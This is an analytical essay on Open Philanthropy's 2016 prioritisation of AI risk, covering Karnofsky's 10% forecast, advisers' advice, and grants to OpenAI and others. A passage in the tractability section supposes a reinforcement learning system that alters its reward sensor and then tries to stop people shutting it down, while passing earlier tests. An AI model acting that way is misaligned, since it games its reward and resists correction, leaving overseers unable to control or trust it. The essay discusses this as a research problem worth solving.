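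In early 2016 staff also approached AI researchers they did not know well, and made a particular effort to find critics. By the time of the decision they had requested 35 conversations and held 25, according to Open Philanthropy. About three-quarters were with senior researchers at companies or tenure-track academics. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, a couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent people whom staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. All the conversations were confidential. Staff came away slightly more positive about the cause.

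"Slightly" is about right. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but this is partly because some of the people most likely to be sceptical refused to talk. Most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question and were speaking to a possible funder. Karnofsky had given the surveys less weight because respondents had not thought hard before answering, and the same objection applies to much of the support he found in these conversations.

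Karnofsky himself raised the risk of an "echo chamber", but by September he was relying more on the effective altruism community. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the community's excitement about a cause had predicted what he would find promising after investigation better than he had expected. That is a weak test of the community's judgement, because by then its members were helping to shape his own. An outside critic made a similar complaint in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, though about a donation service called EA Funds and not about AI. The critic argued that effective altruists had moved from evaluating programmes to assuming that they were themselves effective.

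The most obvious objection to the case is that outsiders can't check it. The list of problems, the six researchers' individual views and the 25 conversations were all private. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that it was not realistic to aim at being "highly convincing" and that he could see no way for readers to reach his view of the core problems without becoming experts or building their own close relationships with experts. This is a fair answer from a funder that has to act on what it knows, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe the 10% estimate. Open Philanthropy could also have disclosed more without breaking a confidence, for instance by publishing the spread of the six estimates without names. Outsiders soon had less information about its grants in general, because from September 2016 it no longer wrote detailed accounts of them by default, as *Why we don't write in detail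 about every grant* explains.

Some later critics thought the errors were in the opposite direction. A commenter on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* argued that several of Open Philanthropy's later reports on AI timing had similar faults, and suspected that social pressure had pushed the dates too far into the future, but admitted that this was hard to disprove. If the suspicion is right, the echo chamber existed but made people too cautious about predicting early dates.

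### From a probability to a priority

Karnofsky's published estimate, a chance of at least 10% within 20 years, covers only the arrival of transformative AI. The importance of the cause also depends on the chance that transformative AI leads to catastrophe and the chance that a grant helps prevent it, and he gave no figure for either. If transformative AI had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, for instance, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years was at least 0.5%; at 0.1%, it was at least 0.01%. Open Philanthropy expected the effects of AI to be good on balance, and Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions. He still judged the possible damage so great that the cause was an outlier in importance, which may well be right.

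The argument that the field was neglected was simpler. Only a few organisations worked on the risks, most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Musk, the main donor to FLI's grants, had shifted his focus to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale, though he acknowledged that the laboratories might eventually pursue every useful line of work themselves.

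Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think that transformative AI would arrive so late, and use such different methods, that technical work done now would almost certainly be irrelevant. The 10% estimate weakened this objection, because if AI did arrive within 20 years, it might well resemble the systems of 2016. His conversations had also turned up problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. In one, a capable enough reinforcement learning system might discover that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, and then try to stop anyone from shutting the system down. It could pass every earlier test because it had not yet discovered this.

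The worry that early work would be irrelevant looks much weaker now, because deep learning is still the basis of the leading systems and their developers still struggle with systems that earn rewards in unintended ways. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, one of the researchers Beckstead interviewed in 2015, thinks fixing this problem will help with the next few generations of models.

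The estimate therefore supported both the urgency of the cause and the usefulness of working on it. Without it, Karnofsky wrote, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. He called the decision a bet in the spirit of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few very large successes. At first, Open Philanthropy mostly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than its money.

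### The estimate at its halfway point

The 20-year period ends in May 2036, and just over half of it has passed. AI has not yet met the rough definition. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be visible in both. The detailed definition is harder to judge because its tests for research and jobs depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

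AI has come closest on research. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and METR found that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before. But the definition requires AI to do all of a scientist's work unaided. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), 张 reports that three researchers who debated the question in September agreed on much of the progress but doubted that current systems could choose their own goals well. Whether AI has met the definition also can't be judged soon, because people must eventually credit the resulting technology with transforming the world, and that could take decades.

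The jobs test is easier to measure. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is rapid progress, but the index covers only remote work, and many of the world's jobs in 2016 were on farms, on building sites and in shops. AI might reach half of all wages sooner than half of all jobs, because office work tends to pay more. But even for office work, the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs, because such models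 still lack basic abilities to learn.

Armies and police forces use AI widely, but AI-centred technology has not yet transformed the world on anything like the required scale.

If transformative AI has not arrived, does that count against Karnofsky? Hardly. Suppose that the chance was exactly 10% over 20 years and the same every year. Call the yearly chance p. Then:

- (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.90, so p is about 0.5%.
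- (1 − p)¹⁰ = √0.90 ≈ 0.949, so the chance of arrival in the first ten years is about 5.1%.

Someone who believed this would have been about 95% sure of seeing nothing by May 2026, while someone who gave a 1% chance over the 20 years would have been 99.5% sure. These forecasts are so close that the first decade's outcome is little evidence for one over the other. In reality the chance probably rose over time as the technology improved, which makes the first ten years even less informative.

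The outcome in 2036 will say more. A common way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Forecast | Score if transformative AI arrives by May 2036 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A forecaster who says 10% instead of 1% scores 0.10 lower if the event doesn't happen and 2.30 higher if it does. On average, 10% scores better than 1% whenever the true chance is above about 4%, and 50% scores better than 10% whenever the true chance is above about 27%.

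Karnofsky's own forecast can't go in the table because "at least 10%" is a minimum, and someone who believed 10% and someone who believed 90% could both have agreed with it. That made it a sensible basis for a decision, since he only needed to know whether the chance was high enough to act on, but it also made the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

Later estimates suggest that the 10% floor was low. Open Philanthropy never adopted an official date, and its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* stresses that staff often disagree. Cotra, who then worked there, published a median estimate of about 2050 in 2020 and moved it to about 2040 two years later. Todd scored forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company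 leaders overestimated it only slightly. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's decision to listen to people close to the research, though 18 months of benchmark scores and revenue are a limited test of a 20-year forecast.

The researcher Ege Erdil is among those who expect AI to take longer to transform the economy. He predicted that it would take at least 30 to 35 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. By November 2026, his median estimate for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50%. Even Erdil's 20%, which covers little more than two years, is twice the 10% minimum that Karnofsky set for a twenty-year period.

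## What the researchers advised funders to do, and what came of it

When Karnofsky made AI risk a priority in May 2016, he told Open Philanthropy's readers that he saw few projects ready for funding. The researchers its staff had interviewed had already suggested ways to create some. Much of what they suggested did happen later, though often for other reasons.

### From advice to grants

Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. In 2014 he told GiveWell that the best way to create one might be a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers. He expected them to need a few years to publish the framework and get some useful results. After that, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or the National Science Foundation might pay for a full research programme, but he thought neither was likely to do so earlier.

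Something close to his framework appeared in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five problems in terms that machine learning researchers already used. They included how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to make it behave well in situations unlike its training. In the months before, Open Philanthropy's staff had been working with several technical advisers to identify the most important known challenges, and Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his May post within days. The overlap in people and dates makes some connection likely. There is no sign that Russell's suggestion played a part. The closest event to the retreat he suggested was FLI's conference in January 2015, which was larger and shorter.

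DARPA, a US government agency, called for proposals on explainable AI in August 2016, before the framework had matured. It wanted military users to know when to trust a system. The call came too soon for the paper to have prompted it.

Dietterich told GiveWell that research grants would probably interest academics in safety, but that proposals might be hard to evaluate. The FLI grant round of 2015 supports his first point. According to Open Philanthropy, about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have taken part if non-technical staff had chosen them. Dietterich also hoped that the NSF would fund safety research in the long run. It did so in 2023 through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million that Open Philanthropy partly funded. This closely matches his advice,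 but because it came nine years later, it is weak evidence that anyone was following it.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell led. Russell had asked for a retreat and government money, so the grant did not simply follow his advice. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, described the strategy behind such grants in a talk. He said a new field needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, named the grants to Russell's centre and to Bengio's group in Montreal as the largest to senior academics.

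Bostrom wanted the field to try many approaches. He suggested to Open Philanthropy that funders pick capable people rather than promising projects, for example by supporting someone for two years and then looking at the results. He thought that research with near-term uses would find money anyway, so philanthropists should favour stranger problems that would arise only with human-level AI, even if those problems were unlikely to exist. The grants fit this advice fairly well. Besides the machine learning groups, Open Philanthropy supported MIRI, whose work was much more mathematical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Beckstead, who had interviewed Bostrom, investigated the grant.

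Russell's centre and Bostrom's institute both later received grants, so some of the people who told Open Philanthropy that the field deserved money benefited from its funding. This is hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who know the most about it usually work in it. But it makes their agreement weaker evidence that the field needed money.

The best-documented link between advice and action is the AI Fellowship for PhD students. In 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended five areas of research to Open Philanthropy:

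- algorithms that learn people's values, so that programmers don't have to write them in by hand
- calibration, which means that a system knows how likely it is to be right
- decisions that people can understand
- robustness when the context changes
- better user interfaces

The fellowship's example topics were mostly about reward learning, reliability and interpretability, which are close to the advisers' points about values, context and understanding. Open Philanthropy had collected these topics from its technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers. Applicants could also propose their own topics, as Bostrom would have wanted. Eckersley and Gillula told Open Philanthropy in May 2016 that safety research lacked a pipeline of well-funded fellowships and professorships, but Karnofsky had proposed fellowships earlier that month.

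The field has since grown far beyond the two million-dollar institutes of 2015. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a single non-profit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The large AI companies have safety teams, and Britain has had a government institute for testing advanced models since 2023. Dewey had proposed tracking the field's growth to learn which grants worked, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Tracking growth is better than nothing, but it is a poor measure of a funder's influence because ChatGPT would have drawn people and money to the subject anyway.

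### The risk of speeding AI up

Funding the training of safety researchers might hasten the dangers of AI, because the knowledge they need would also help them build it. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers said that getting researchers in their field to think about its social effects seemed more important than speeding up the field.

Christiano was less worried about speed. He told Open Philanthropy that he was highly uncertain about the overall effect of faster progress, because it might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but AI might also help with other threats to human survival. He thought that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants hastened progress, because its involvement might make the whole field more safety-minded. Eckersley and Gillula mentioned another argument for speed, which is that if general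 AI arrives later, more computing hardware will be available for it to exploit. They knew of arguments on both sides and drew no conclusion.

Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that adding 100 talented people to safety research and another 100 to AI development would greatly reduce the risk on balance, even if faster development was harmful in itself. His reason was that the safety field was so much smaller. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 50 people work on safety and 10,000 on development, that advanced AI is 20 years away, and that the speed of development is proportional to the number of developers:

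- Safety research grows from 50 people to 150, an increase of 200%.
- Development grows from 10,000 people to 10,100, an increase of 1%, so advanced AI arrives after 20 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 19.8 years.
- Before it arrives, the safety field does 150 × 19.8 ≈ 2,970 researcher-years of work, instead of 50 × 20 = 1,000.

The argument depends on the unstated premise that the newcomers stay in the field they joined and that their work does not advance the other field. The table shows what happens when this premise is false.

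| Case | Safety researchers | Years until advanced AI | Researcher-years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins either field | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 join each field and stay | 150 | 19.8 | 2,970 |
| Half of the safety newcomers switch to development | 100 | 19.7 | 1,970 |
| 80 of them switch, and the newcomers' ideas double the speed of all development | 70 | 9.8 | 690 |

Ideas that spread can overturn Bostrom's conclusion even though people switching fields cannot, because one good idea makes thousands of developers faster. If the newcomers doubled the speed of development, just over half of those who joined safety would have to stay there to break even. The calculation also leaves out that governments and the public have less time to adapt if AI arrives sooner.

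One such idea appeared in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published a method in which people rate a system's behaviour and the system learns from the ratings. It was an attempt to teach machines what people want, as the advisers had recommended, and Dewey thought it a "really promising research direction" for safety. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so research done for safety helped make the technology commercially successful. ChatGPT set off a wave of investment and competition.

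### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit that mostly worked on making AI more capable. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in response. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety, rather than on what the money would buy.

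The reasoning followed from Karnofsky's 10% estimate. AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy predicted OpenAI's influence well, but it did not discuss on the grant page whether its support might speed up AI, although Beckstead had heard both Christiano's and Bostrom's views on that question less than two years earlier.

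The page ends with a disclosure of personal ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable organisations largely on its technical advisers' views, and that it had discussed the grant to OpenAI with those advisers. It did not name the ones it consulted. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose the ties, but disclosure couldn't make the advice independent. Its staff did also talk to other AI laboratories and safety groups.

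Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI already had so much money that it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Moskovitz, who provided much of the money, agrees that the grant made little difference to OpenAI but thinks this counts in the grant's favour. In later comments online, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at effectively zero. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit company sooner. He hopes that taking part slowed AI down, and doubts that it sped AI up. He also wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal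 reasons might limit what anyone could say publicly.

If the money hardly mattered, the grant's value depends on the board seat, and its main drawback is the endorsement, which may have helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety. Outsiders can't measure either very well. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor. Toner, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. The episode shows that safety-minded directors could use their formal power, but that this power was not enough when staff and investors sided with Altman.

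Karnofsky defended the grant when he spoke to Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he disagreed that OpenAI had been a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not just to boost it. Open Philanthropy's general tolerance for failure adds little to this defence, because hits-based giving can excuse a grant that only loses money much more easily than one that makes the danger worse.

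### Anthropic and the advisers' later careers

The competitor was Anthropic, which Amodei, his sister, Olah and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose. Tallinn, the MIRI donor whom GiveWell's staff had consulted ten years earlier, led its first round of investment, and Moskovitz took part. Steinhardt runs a research group at Berkeley, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

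Amodei and Olah work on safety at Anthropic, which also builds some of the most capable models, so they fit neither of Bostrom's two groups. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, critics worry that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier encourage a race, which could cancel out some or all of the benefit of its safety research. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, replied in the interview that a leading company can do things outsiders can't: develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and collect evidence about what the newest systems can do.

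He also denied that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He said many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stopped working on capabilities. He would like AI to advance more slowly, other things being equal, but he thought their stopping would do more harm than good.

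That may be a good reason not to leave in 2025, when several rich companies were already racing, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic in 2021 was harmless, because one more strong competitor gave the others a reason to hurry. The critics are probably right about speed. Karnofsky himself is not confident that Anthropic's influence on safety makes up for it. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of any such work doing more good than harm in the very long run is barely above 50%, and that he has to live with the possibility that his own overall impact will be negative. He is also married to Anthropic's president, and so has a large financial stake in the company.

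Other Open Philanthropy staff have made the same move. Carlsmith left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls that the team he came to lead summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and he thinks this focus was prescient.

The former advisers may now give away more money than the funder they advised. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include Amodei and Olah, say they will donate 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends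 on the two listings. Many of the researchers who check these companies' work could then rely on fortunes made from them, which would be a much larger conflict of interest than the one on the 2017 grant page.

### Whether regulation was premature

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy wrote that advocating regulation would be premature, because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well. Karnofsky gave more reasons in his May 2016 post. Regulation might slow systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. It might also turn AI researchers against anyone who brought up risk. He worried that if he paid people to think about misuse, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which would make hasty rules more likely.

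Staff guessed that careful policy analysis would make bad regulation less likely, and Karnofsky was interested in supporting institutions that could judge when governments should step in, even if their answer was "not for the foreseeable future". But the 2015 report also listed, as a point in favour of technical research, that visible work on the risks might reduce the perceived need for regulation. That treats less regulation as the safer outcome, which the report had not established, given how much uncertainty it expressed about the danger.

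The professors were somewhat keener on policy. Dietterich told GiveWell that people already needed to discuss rules for self-driving cars and ways to certify medical devices that keep learning after approval. He wanted a foundation to bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and economists. Open Philanthropy was slow to find such people. Dewey admitted in 2017 that its work on how governments and companies should respond to AI was "scattered and experimental", and that staff were not sure how to build this field. Its first very large policy grant came in 2019, when it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises American policymakers. Open Philanthropy later paid for fellowships that place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and government agencies.

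Karnofsky now puts much more weight on government. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get risk down to a low level without public policy playing an important role, because real safety requires everyone to follow the same rules. He rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. These views are partly consistent with his earlier ones. In 2016 he opposed regulating only the AI systems of that time, and he still thinks governments should leave most other technologies alone. Hanson's advice in 2019 to wait until people knew more is closer to a general case for delay.

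The history of the European Union's AI Act supports both sides. The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal around specific uses of AI, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. A law written in 2016 would probably have fit the technology even less well. But the Act took three years to pass, and most of its requirements were to apply later still. If there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, as Open Philanthropy estimated, governments needed AI expertise long before they needed rules. Open Philanthropy was right not to campaign for regulation in 2016, but its estimate gave it good reason to start training experts for government sooner than it did.
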